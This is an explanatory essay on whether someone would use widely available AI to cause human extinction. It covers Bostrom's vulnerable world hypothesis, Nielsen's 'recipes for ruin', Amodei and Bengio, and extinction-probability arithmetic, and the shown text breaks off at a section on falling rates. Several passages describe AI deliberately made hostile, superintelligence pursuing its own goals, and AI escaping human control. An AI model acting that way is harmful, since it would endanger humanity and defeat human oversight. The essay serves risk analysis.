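# Would someone use AI to cause human extinction if everyone had the means?

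## What the claim says and what it assumes

Some scientists, philosophers and technologists have argued that if everyone had access to a technology that could end humanity, somebody would eventually use it to do so. In recent years, several of them have applied this argument to artificial intelligence, suggesting that a sufficiently capable AI system could give an ordinary person more destructive power than any individual has ever had. The argument is about people deliberately misusing AI. A better-known worry is that an AI system might escape human control and pursue its own aims. The two overlap only when someone deliberately builds a hostile AI.

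The claim is that if an AI able to cause human extinction were available to everyone, some individual would use it to do so. It addresses only what people would do with such an AI, and takes for granted that the AI can exist and that everyone would get access to it.

A person can accept the conditional and still think extinction unlikely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone sees a 10 per cent chance that any AI could ever enable one person to kill everybody, a 20 per cent chance that this capability would then spread to nearly everyone, and a 99 per cent chance that somebody would then use it. The chance of extinction by this route is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.99, or about 2 per cent, even though the last step is nearly certain. But rejecting the conditional does not guarantee safety, because humanity could also die out through an accident, a war or an AI that nobody controls.

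In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio divides the problem in a similar way, asking readers to put separate probabilities on four statements. The first is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford. The second and third assume that this has happened. The second is that someone intentionally gives such an AI a goal whose achievement would be catastrophic, and the third is that someone instructs it carelessly enough to make it autonomous and dangerous. The fourth is that existing defences protect humanity anyway. Bengio's list is useful because it includes defence as a separate question, which the conditional claim leaves out.

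People who disagree about the claim are often disagreeing about different parts of it. Some deny that the capability can exist, because they doubt that one person could kill everyone, even with expert help. Those who expect defenders with equally good AI to defeat any attempt are in effect denying the same thing. Others think that governments and companies could keep the capability from spreading. Only those who think that nobody would try, or that the police would catch the few who did, dispute that someone would cause extinction if everyone had the means.

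### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than today's AI. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies he saw coming: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, he wrote that nuclear weapons had required raw materials that almost nobody could get and information that governments protected, while biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He expected the newer technologies to require only knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities, and foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

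Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but an organism or machine that copies itself can turn one small act into a very large one. He had in mind people like Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist", Joy wrote. The remark suggests that, even in Joy's picture, safety still depended heavily on how few people have the right training. An AI that could provide that expertise to anyone would remove this protection, which is roughly why Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy's passage at length in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

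Joy thought the outcome was still open. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and he was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. He wanted to keep everyone from getting the means, which is the condition in the claim.

Three years later, the astronomer Martin Rees expressed the idea in an article for *Times Higher Education*, where he imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine". One person's irrational act, or even one person's error, could then "do us all in". This is broader than the claim about deliberate use because it includes mistakes, but weaker because Rees wrote "could" and not "would".

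Rees then immediately questioned whether so extreme a situation could ever arise. He suggested that it might be too unstable, and compared it to a house of cards, which nobody can build beyond a certain height. Well before anyone could destroy the world, millions of people would be able to cause disasters as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time, and a lone fanatic would be enough to cause one. If such disasters kept happening, and people understood that nobody could prevent them, society might corrode and regress before anyone built the doomsday machine. People use Rees's image to argue for the second half of the conditional, but his argument also gives a reason to doubt the first half.

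Later writers, including Bengio, Amodei, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, have developed the idea further. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, holds that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it will confer and the barriers to dangerous technologies it will lower, whether or not any AI "goes rogue".

### The terms

An *extinction-capable AI* is an AI system whose help or action would be enough for its user to kill all humans. A system that could describe a deadly weapon would not be extinction-capable for most people if they still needed a rare laboratory or ten skilled colleagues. A system would also not qualify if the world's hospitals, armies and governments could be counted on to defeat its best plan. The capability therefore depends on the world as well as the software, and the same system might have it in one decade and lack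 it in the next.

A person might use such a system in three quite different ways.

- **As an adviser.** The AI explains and the human does the work. Amodei compares this to technical support: the system walks someone of average ability through a complicated process over weeks or months and helps whenever something goes wrong. The person still needs money, materials, steady hands and a good deal of patience.
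- **As an agent.** The human states the goal and the AI carries out the plan. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes systems that work on a task for days or weeks, order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. Much less then depends on the skill or persistence of the user.
- **As an AI deliberately built to be hostile.** Here the human makes or alters a system so that destroying humanity is its own goal, and lets it run. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post from 2023, calls this the simplest scenario to understand: once a recipe for such a system is generally accessible, one or a few genocidal humans are enough. Somebody has already acted it out as a joke, with a program called Chaos-GPT that had instructions to destroy humanity and nothing like the competence to do it.

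The differences matter because a safeguard against one kind of use may not work against another. An adviser or agent can refuse a request, but a system built to be hostile can't be relied on to do so. An attacker who relies on an adviser can also change their mind partway through, while one who has released a hostile AI might be too late to stop it.

Nobody has shown that any publicly available AI system is extinction-capable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, answers the question of whether doomsday is possible yet with "We're not there yet". It cites the International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. That conclusion rests on evidence from before December 2025 and concerns loss of control, so it says little about misuse. The same report notes that several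 developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Helping a novice develop a weapon is still far from helping a novice kill everyone. Amodei, who worries a great deal about novices getting such help, writes that the most extreme biological dangers would take a model "far more capable than any we have today".

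*Wide availability* means that almost anyone can obtain the dangerous capability itself, not just an account with a system that withholds it. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use general-purpose AI at almost a billion, but using it doesn't give them the dangerous capability if the companies behind it can block dangerous requests. Developers have less control over open-weight models, because they publish the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. Price also limits availability. A system that a midsize company could afford, which is the threshold in Bengio's first statement, would be available to far more people than nuclear weapons are, but still far from everyone.

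A *single actor* is one person, or a group small enough to act without the consent of any wider body, such as a handful of conspirators. A government does not qualify, nor does a company whose board would have to approve. *Existential Terrorism*, by the security scholars Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), points out that a group that wants to destroy the world needs most of its members to share that wish, and that far fewer belief systems could unite a group around it than could move one disturbed individual. AI would remove that obstacle if it made accomplices unnecessary.

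### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

An event that killed a billion of the world's roughly eight billion people would be the worst disaster in history, but about seven billion would survive. Writers on both sides often treat arguments that one person could cause a catastrophe like this as if they were arguments that one person could cause extinction.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that some level of technology may make the "devastation of civilization" extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (1.2 billion people out of eight billion), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He also defines a stronger version of the hypothesis, about the extinction of intelligent life or the permanent ruin of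 its prospects, but sets it aside because he is interested in what would justify drastic political change, and the weaker version is enough for that. Citing the paper as an argument that one person could end the human race therefore overstates its claim.

Amodei's wording is closest to the claim. If many malicious people had an easy way to kill, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it". But that sentence is about killing millions of people, roughly a thousandth of humanity. Bengio leaves the scale open, imagining someone who asks an AI for ways "to destroy humanity or a large fraction of it".

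The word "existential" adds to the confusion because it doesn't always mean extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible. It calls a risk existential when humanity could never regain its full potential, which includes a permanent totalitarian regime under which billions of people go on living. Kallenborn and Ackerman count both extinction and a global collapse of civilisation as existential harm. Axios notes that "doom" also varies in meaning, with some people using it for literal extinction and others for the loss of control over society. A few works separate these outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, treats literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment under separate headings.

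The distinction matters because the claim about extinction is harder to establish at almost every point than a claim about a lesser catastrophe. An attack that kills everyone must reach people on remote islands and in sealed shelters, while one that kills most people in large cities need not. The motive is also rarer. Many people have wanted to kill a great many others, usually members of a group they hated, but someone who wants *everyone* dead must include family, allies and self. A lesser catastrophe also leaves survivors who can respond. After a first attack that killed millions, they might restrict access to the technology or no longer be able to build it, and either would end wide availability before anyone had used it to cause extinction.

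A catastrophe short of extinction would still be serious, but evidence that someone would cause one is weaker evidence that someone would cause extinction.

### What "inevitable" can mean

People who defend the claim often say that extinction would be inevitable once everyone had the means. The word has at least three strengths.

The strongest version of the claim is that if everyone had the means to cause human extinction with AI, it is logically certain that someone would use them. This is false, because it is logically possible, however improbable, that eight billion people could each end humanity and none ever does. None of the writers discussed here claims otherwise.

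A second meaning is *certain given unlimited time*. If every year brought some chance of a successful attempt, and that chance never shrank towards zero, one would eventually happen. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that extinction would come early. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The catastrophe would be *premature* extinction. The reasoning also assumes that the danger lasts long enough, which it may not. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that begin with a discovery and can end when protection becomes affordable. He adds that his hypothesis "does not imply that civilization is doomed", because people might change the conditions that make the world vulnerable.

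The third meaning, *very likely within decades*, is the one that matters for decisions by people alive today. It is also the hardest to defend, because it depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. "Sooner or later" could mean either this or the claim about unlimited time. Amodei is more careful than the phrase suggests. He would bet against an immediate attack once one became widely possible, but he thinks the risk of a major attack becomes serious when added up "across millions of people and a few years of time". In the same essay, he calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

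## The case that someone would use it

Bostrom begins with a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and atomic bombs. Scientists later found that a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which take a lot of money and effort to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had turned out differently and anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

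In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and every explanation spreads the secret further. He might convince the United States government to act, as he and Albert Einstein did in real life, but the government would then have to close university physics departments without saying what it was afraid of. Some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason, and so would scientists abroad. Officials could try to confiscate all the glass and batteries instead. They would probably have the political support to do it after a few cities had been destroyed, but by then some people would have hidden a supply. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, what remains of society lives without glass or electricity,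 under constant surveillance, and may execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down entirely.

Bostrom's story changes only how hard the weapon is to make. Its people are no worse than those who lived through the 1930s and 1940s, so that one physical fact accounts for the difference between the two histories. He concludes that humanity was lucky. A calculation in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) suggests that the escape was rather narrow. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000, while the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The bomb was hard to build because of the material it required, and it wasn't obvious in advance that physics would impose that obstacle.

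### When one success is enough

Bostrom generalizes this example into what he calls a *Type-1 vulnerability*, which exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual" would very probably devastate civilization with it if the world stayed in its "semi-anarchic default condition".

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives. The *apocalyptic residual* consists of the few people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

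These people need not know one another or want the same thing. Bostrom's examples of their motives include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. The threat of punishment doesn't deter them, because they are already willing to accept it. They are a danger only if some of them also have the means, and so far very few of them have had nuclear weapons. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had such weapons, and no non-state group was believed ever to have had one. If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do it, there would be little cause for alarm while a handful of actors had that ability, but much more if millions of people did.

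How easy the technology has to be depends on how much damage a single use does. Bostrom compares several imaginary cases.

| Scenario | What it takes | Result of one success | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Almost anyone, one afternoon at the kitchen sink | A portable bomb that can destroy a city | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | One bulky, much smaller bomb | Perhaps not |
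| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, one year | An organism that can kill billions from a single release | Yes |

In the first case, no single bomber could devastate civilization. Hundreds would each have to destroy a city, but they wouldn't need to coordinate, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds would do it. He says this "almost follows" from the law of large numbers, the rule that averages become predictable in large groups. The "almost" is important because the conclusion also requires each randomly chosen person to have some small but real chance of wanting to do such a thing, which is an assumption about people and doesn't follow from the law.

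The other two cases require the same effort and differ only in what happens afterwards. With moderately easy nukes, most cities would probably escape, because each further explosion would require another team to work for a year. With moderately easy bio-doom, one successful team would be enough, and Bostrom expects one to succeed within a few years. He points out that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Their attempts are good evidence that organised groups will pursue weapons of mass destruction, but weaker evidence that they would release something they expected to kill billions, including their own supporters.

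Extinction falls under the bio-doom case. Hundreds of separate attacks on cities could ruin civilization but leave most people alive, whereas killing everyone would take something that spreads or acts across the whole world. The argument that someone would cause extinction therefore requires far fewer willing people than "easy nukes" does, perhaps only one, but a far more powerful technology.

Bostrom doesn't claim that such a technology exists. His threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population is more than double the share that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but far short of everyone. He calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

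In one passage Bostrom does consider the death of every human. He suggests that if a new technology made it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, the most that person could kill might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. These odds reflect almost complete uncertainty, and no evidence favours them over others. He uses them to argue that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because in most cases where the original number would have been enough to cause a catastrophe, half of it would be too.

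### What AI adds

Bostrom's argument applies to any technology. AI could make it more pressing in several ways, first by discovering the dangerous technology. Nielsen calls such a discovery a *recipe for ruin*, meaning something cheap and easy to make and use that could end humanity or kill most people. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows of one, so much of his case is about why one might exist unnoticed.

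In his 2023 notes, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one and would find the idea implausible. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen. With an intense spark and a little oxygen to start it, a fire could spread from grain to grain and burn everything in its path. The inhabitants would be safe only as long as they didn't understand this chemistry.

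Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, considers it "very likely" that artificial superintelligence, by which he means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, would find recipes for ruin. He notes that "a very slow-moving species" discovered all the threats known so far. Superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. He argues that nature could have missed such recipes over the past few billion years, even if they are easy to carry out on Earth, because natural processes combine matter at random and have produced only a minute fraction of its possible arrangements. Somebody who understands a material can look directly for the dangerous arrangements, and scientists hope to use AI for this kind of directed search.

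The imaginary planet shows that a civilization could be in great danger without knowing it, but not that Earth is in that position. Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that a discovery that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable is extremely unlikely, even without stronger government. He thinks the choice between these views is the crux of many disagreements about extinction, and observes that people's intuitions about it depend heavily on their training. His later essay treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 no country could have threatened humanity's survival. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, at enormous expense, and Nielsen thinks bioengineering has now put "world-changing destruction" within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. Such destruction is still less than extinction, and the trend doesn't show that extinction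 is possible.

Nielsen also argues that making AI systems obedient would not remove the danger. Much research on AI safety is about *alignment*, which means getting a system to do what people intend. He imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a deadly virus and help release it. A system aligned only with its user would comply. Developers can train systems to refuse, and many do, but then somebody has to decide which knowledge is too dangerous, and armies, open-source groups and believers in unrestricted inquiry will decide differently. The same knowledge can also be both useful and dangerous. Researchers who want to deliver gene therapies with viruses have to learn how viruses spread and avoid the immune system, which would also help someone make a worse virus.

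Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches "safe" for fire. Societies have made buildings, materials and institutions more resistant to fire instead of trying to make matches safe, and this cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Nielsen agrees with sceptics who say he is really worried about scientific ingenuity and not about AI. In his view, AI matters because it would speed up scientific discoveries and reduce the skill and money that people need to use them.

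Amodei observes that killing on a large scale takes both ability and motive, and suspects that people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Someone who would like to kill thousands of strangers is more often a disturbed loner without the training or persistence. There have been rare exceptions, including Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who appears to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei notes that none of them used a contagious organism, which he attributes to a lack of ability. An AI that could guide anyone through the work would give that ability to people who want to kill and have less reason to hold back.

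Amodei supports this pattern by describing a typical scientist and a few famous cases. He offers no statistics, and says only that ability and motive "may" be negatively correlated. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They hold that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing millions or billions is proportional to that number, which AI assistants could multiply many times over. This assumes that the newcomers would be no more likely than the 30,000 to misuse the ability. If Amodei is right, they would be more likely to misuse it, and the danger would grow faster than the number of people able to create pathogens.

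The newcomers might also be worse at completing an attack. Amodei includes this in what he considers the best objection to his own argument, which is that few people might choose biological attacks even if AI made them possible for many. An attacker would risk infection, could not easily aim at particular victims, and would get none of the military-style drama that many violent people fantasise about. The work might also take months of patience, which most disturbed people don't have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". He argues that motives can change for any reason or none, and that committed terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have spent a great deal of time preparing. The desire to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". Patience would also matter much less if an AI agent did the work and the attacker only had to wait.

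In his 2023 post, Bengio argues that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle match human intelligence. He expects that a computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it can copy itself, share what each copy learns and read far more than anyone could. People could then build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals, and it could do catastrophic harm if those goals did not include human well-being. Bengio notes that this shows only that somebody could build a dangerous AI. To argue that somebody would, he points to what he calls "genocidal humans".

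Bengio writes that rage, hatred, psychosis and sociopathy already lead to violence, but the damage is limited because such conditions are somewhat rare and individuals generally don't have the means to cause a catastrophe for humanity. Public instructions for building a hostile AI would give individuals those means, especially if the code and hardware became cheap. The conditions would still be rare, but one or a few people would be enough. They might not need much technical skill, since Bengio expects users to be able to give such a system its goal in ordinary language. He contrasts this with a nuclear bomb, which takes huge amounts of money and expertise and destroys only one city or region. A hostile superintelligence could look for its own way of killing everyone, so its maker wouldn't have to know of one.

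This makes Bengio's version the most direct argument that extinction would result, but it also assumes the most about AI. It requires an AI that is smarter than all humans and that an individual could build or run. The other versions would work with a weaker AI if a recipe for ruin exists and the AI could help someone carry it out.

### The shared argument, premise by premise

Combined and applied to extinction, these writers' reasoning has six premises.

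1. Some method exists by which a single actor, with enough help from AI, could kill every human being in spite of the world's defences. (Empirical)
2. AI that can give this help comes within almost everyone's reach. (Empirical)
3. Among billions of people, at least a few would want to kill everybody and would make a serious attempt. (Empirical)
4. The authorities would not stop all of them in time. (Empirical)
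5. These conditions would last long enough for one attempt to succeed. (Empirical)
6. A single success would be final. (True by definition, since extinction leaves nobody to recover)

If all six are true, someone will eventually use AI to cause human extinction. The conditional claim assumes the first two, so its defenders have to establish the third, fourth and fifth. But much of the writing about AI is about the first two. Nielsen's recipes and Bengio's superintelligence are reasons to think the means could exist. Hendrycks and colleagues explain how the means might spread even if nearly everyone were careful. When several research teams each have a dangerous system, the least cautious team can publish its own and so decide for the others.

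Philosophers were debating the third premise well before the current generation of AI. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) predicted that perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth during this century, and listed AI among the possible means. They argued that people who want to cause large-scale harm may be very rare, but that there are "bound to be" some among so many. As a remedy, they favoured looking for drugs or genetic treatments that make people more moral.

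In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris summed up an earlier statement of Persson and Savulescu's argument as the claim that it takes only one bad man to spoil things for everyone else. Harris allowed that this might be true, in the sense that nobody can rule it out. That concedes much less than Persson and Savulescu wanted, because many things that nobody can rule out never happen. Their premise is also about people who want to cause *large-scale* harm, whereas the outcome they fear most is the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth. People who want to cause large-scale harm certainly exist, but it doesn't follow that someone who wants to end all worthwhile life would be alive, able and determined at the right time.

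Harris also pointed out that if a villain could destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good person could save it just as quickly by killing the villain. Persson and Savulescu replied that the two acts are unequal, because the rescuer saves the world only until the next villain comes along, while a villain who succeeds once destroys it permanently. Their reply explains why the sixth premise matters so much, because it shows that the people protecting humanity have to succeed every time, but it gives no estimate of how many times that will be.

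The fourth premise describes the semi-anarchic default condition, and Bostrom thinks that only much more intensive policing could make it false. The fifth is the least discussed, but Nielsen raises an objection that bears on it. If people in 5000 BCE had been told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they would have thought widespread destruction was the only possible outcome. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and other institutions that made the power easier to live with. Nielsen accepts that this helped a lot, but thinks it foolish to assume that institutions will improve fast enough this time, when AI could increase destructive power within a few years. The history supports the sceptic up to a point, because it shows that societies can adapt to more dangerous individuals. But none of those individuals could kill everyone, and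 there were usually survivors who could learn from their society's mistakes.

Writers who share this reasoning draw different conclusions from it. Bostrom thinks devastation would be extremely likely if a Type-1 vulnerability appeared and nothing else changed, but he leaves open whether one ever will. Nielsen is more confident that AI would uncover technologies that create one. His argument also depends less on people who want to die with everyone else. He thinks ordinary competition for power would push countries and groups to build ever more destructive threats, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. That rivalry might well lead to catastrophe without any one person wanting humanity to end.

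Amodei claims the least. He sees a serious risk, building over some years, of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", not of extinction. He adds that he does not intend anything in his essay to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", and that humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

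## How a tiny chance per person becomes near certainty

When Amodei writes "sooner or later", and Persson and Savulescu write "bound to be", they are relying on the fact that something very unlikely on any one occasion can become likely over many occasions. How likely depends on the chance each time and the number of occasions, figures these writers mostly leave out.

Suppose that N people have an extinction-capable AI, and that each of them has the same small chance, p, of successfully using it to kill everyone in a given year. The chance that any one of them doesn't is 1 − p. If people act independently, so that what one person does gives no information about what another will do, the chance that nobody succeeds that year is 1 − p multiplied by itself once for every person, or (1 − p)^N. Over t years there are Nt chances instead of N, so the probability of at least one success is

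1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

For very small values of p, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718..., and the formula becomes

1 − e^(−λt), with λ = Np.

Here λ is the expected number of successful attempts per year. Since humanity can die out only once, λ is easier to understand in terms of waiting time. The average wait for the first success is 1/λ years, and there is a 50% chance that it comes within about 0.69/λ years.

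The table applies the formula to eight billion people.

| Chance per person per year (p) | Annual rate (λ) | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion (10^−10) | 0.8 | 55% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 billion (10^−11) | 0.08 | 8% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion (10^−12) | 0.008 | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 in 10 trillion (10^−13) | 0.0008 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |

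Engineers also restate a tiny chance as one event in a large number of occasions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would bring down an aircraft to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years. A p of one in ten billion means one extinction per ten billion person-years, and eight billion people live ten billion person-years in 15 months.

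The table supports the view that someone would cause extinction sooner or later, but it also gives reason to doubt any estimate of how soon. The chance of extinction within ten years ranges from almost 100 per cent at the top of the table to below 1 per cent at the bottom, yet all four values of p are far too small to tell apart by intuition.

If people's chances differ, p in the formula is their average. The rate is also 0.8 if 8,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and the billions of others have none. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful idea that everyone has some small chance of wanting to end the world.

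### What goes into p

Nobody can observe p directly, but it is the product of several chances that are easier to think about. The figures below are invented to show how the multiplication works.

| Step | Invented chance | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Has access to the AI | 1 | 8 billion people |
| Wants everyone dead | 1 in a million | 8,000 people |
| Makes a serious attempt in a given year | 1 in 100 | 80 attempts a year |
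| Has a plan that would work if nobody interfered | 1 in 10 | 8 attempts a year |
| Avoids being stopped | 1 in 10 | 0.8 successes a year |

These figures give the top row of the earlier table. If killing everyone were so difficult that only one plan in ten million would work, and everything else stayed the same, the rate would drop to 0.0000008 and the chance of extinction over a century would be less than 0.01 per cent. There would still be 8,000 people who wanted extinction and 80 who tried to cause it every year. If no plan could work, the chance would be zero however many people tried.

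A sceptic therefore needs only one of the factors to be very close to zero. Reducing one factor tenfold would help, but most people would still not consider the result safe. If the police caught 99 attackers out of 100 instead of 90, the rate would drop from 0.8 to 0.08, and the chance of extinction would take about ten years instead of one to reach 55 per cent.

Each chance in the table applies only to people who have passed the previous steps. The average person's success rate would be wrong here, because people who want everyone dead may be unusually bad at carrying out long projects, as Amodei suspects. Their own success rate today would also be wrong if an AI agent would do the work for them.

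Murray and colleagues break down AI misuse in much the same way, multiplying the number of people or groups making a type of attack, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They first estimate ranges for these without AI, then ask experts how much AI would change them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, again separating the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds.

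*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine models of cyberattacks. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The paper advises against using its exact figures to make decisions, but the pattern suggests that anyone estimating p for extinction should not assume that AI would change only the chance of success, since people who would never have tried alone might try if it looked easy.

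Cybersecurity researchers can check their models against thousands of real attacks, but there is no data to check a model of human extinction against. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. But few people had the means in those years, so the limit is little help in estimating the risk if everyone had them.

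### How long a civilization might last

Two researchers have used this kind of reasoning to explain why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950, "Where are they?"

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), Sotos models what happens when the number of people able to end a civilization grows from a few to thousands or millions. The first of his two parameters reflects how deadly biotechnology has become, and is in effect the number of people who could use it to end civilization. The second reflects psychology and society, and is in effect the chance that each of them does so in a given year. Sotos shows that a civilization's lifetime must be less than 1 divided by the product of the two. For example, if a million people had the means and each had a 1 in 100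 million chance of using them per year, the product would be 0.01 and the limit would be 100 years. This limit equals the average wait of 1/λ given earlier.

Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to help set the first parameter. The model then gave human civilization a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for the second parameter. Sotos also calculated that only one civilization in 10^24 would be left after 80 median lifetimes. At a constant rate, half of the remaining civilizations end in each median lifetime, and 80 halvings divide their number by about 10^24.

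The arithmetic is sound, but the forecast is only as reliable as its parameters. Publication records can show how many people work with biotechnology, but not whether any of them could end civilization with it. The model also forecasts the end of technical civilization, which some people could survive, rather than human extinction.

Cooper goes further in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), arguing that every species that reaches space will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Even so, Cooper discusses ways to protect humanity, mainly in the short term. An attack that killed many people but not everyone would also slow the process, because it would reduce N by killing some would-be attackers.

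Our failure to detect other civilizations is weak evidence for either argument. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, argues that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain it. If 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the other 1 per cent would still leave most of the puzzle unsolved. Sandberg and colleagues think there may be no puzzle, because given the scientific uncertainty, it is not at all unlikely that humans are alone in the observable universe. They conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about humanity's survival.

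### What happens when nobody knows p

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* makes an argument about aliens that applies to extinction too. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying best guesses for several factors, which tends to give a large number. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains the mistake with a coin toss. If heads means a galaxy full of civilizations and tails means none, the average number is large, but it isn't strange to find none, because the coin may simply have landed tails.

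Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that p is exactly zero, perhaps because no method of killing everyone exists, and a 50 per cent chance that p is one in ten billion. The chance of extinction within ten years is then about 50 per cent, because extinction is impossible in the first case and almost certain in the second. It can never rise above 50 per cent, however much time passes. Putting the average rate of 0.4 into the formula gives 98 per cent, which is wrong because it ignores the possibility that p is zero.

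The same thing happens, less dramatically, when p is certainly above zero but nobody knows how large it is. Suppose p is equally likely to be any of five values, each ten times smaller than the last, from one in a billion down to one in ten trillion. If you work out the chance of extinction within ten years for each value and then average the five results, you get 53 per cent. If you average the rates first, you get about 1.8 a year, which seems to make extinction within ten years more than 99.9999 per cent likely. The second figure is so much higher because most of the average rate comes from the largest value, which has only a one in five chance of being correct.

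So a person who is unsure about p should not be nearly certain about extinction, even if their average estimate of the rate is high. But a 53 per cent chance of extinction in ten years would still be an emergency, and so would a far lower one.

### Falling rates

The calculation so far assumes that the annual rate stays constant. The argument that catastrophe is inevitable depends heavily on this assumption, as people found when they made the same argument about nuclear war.

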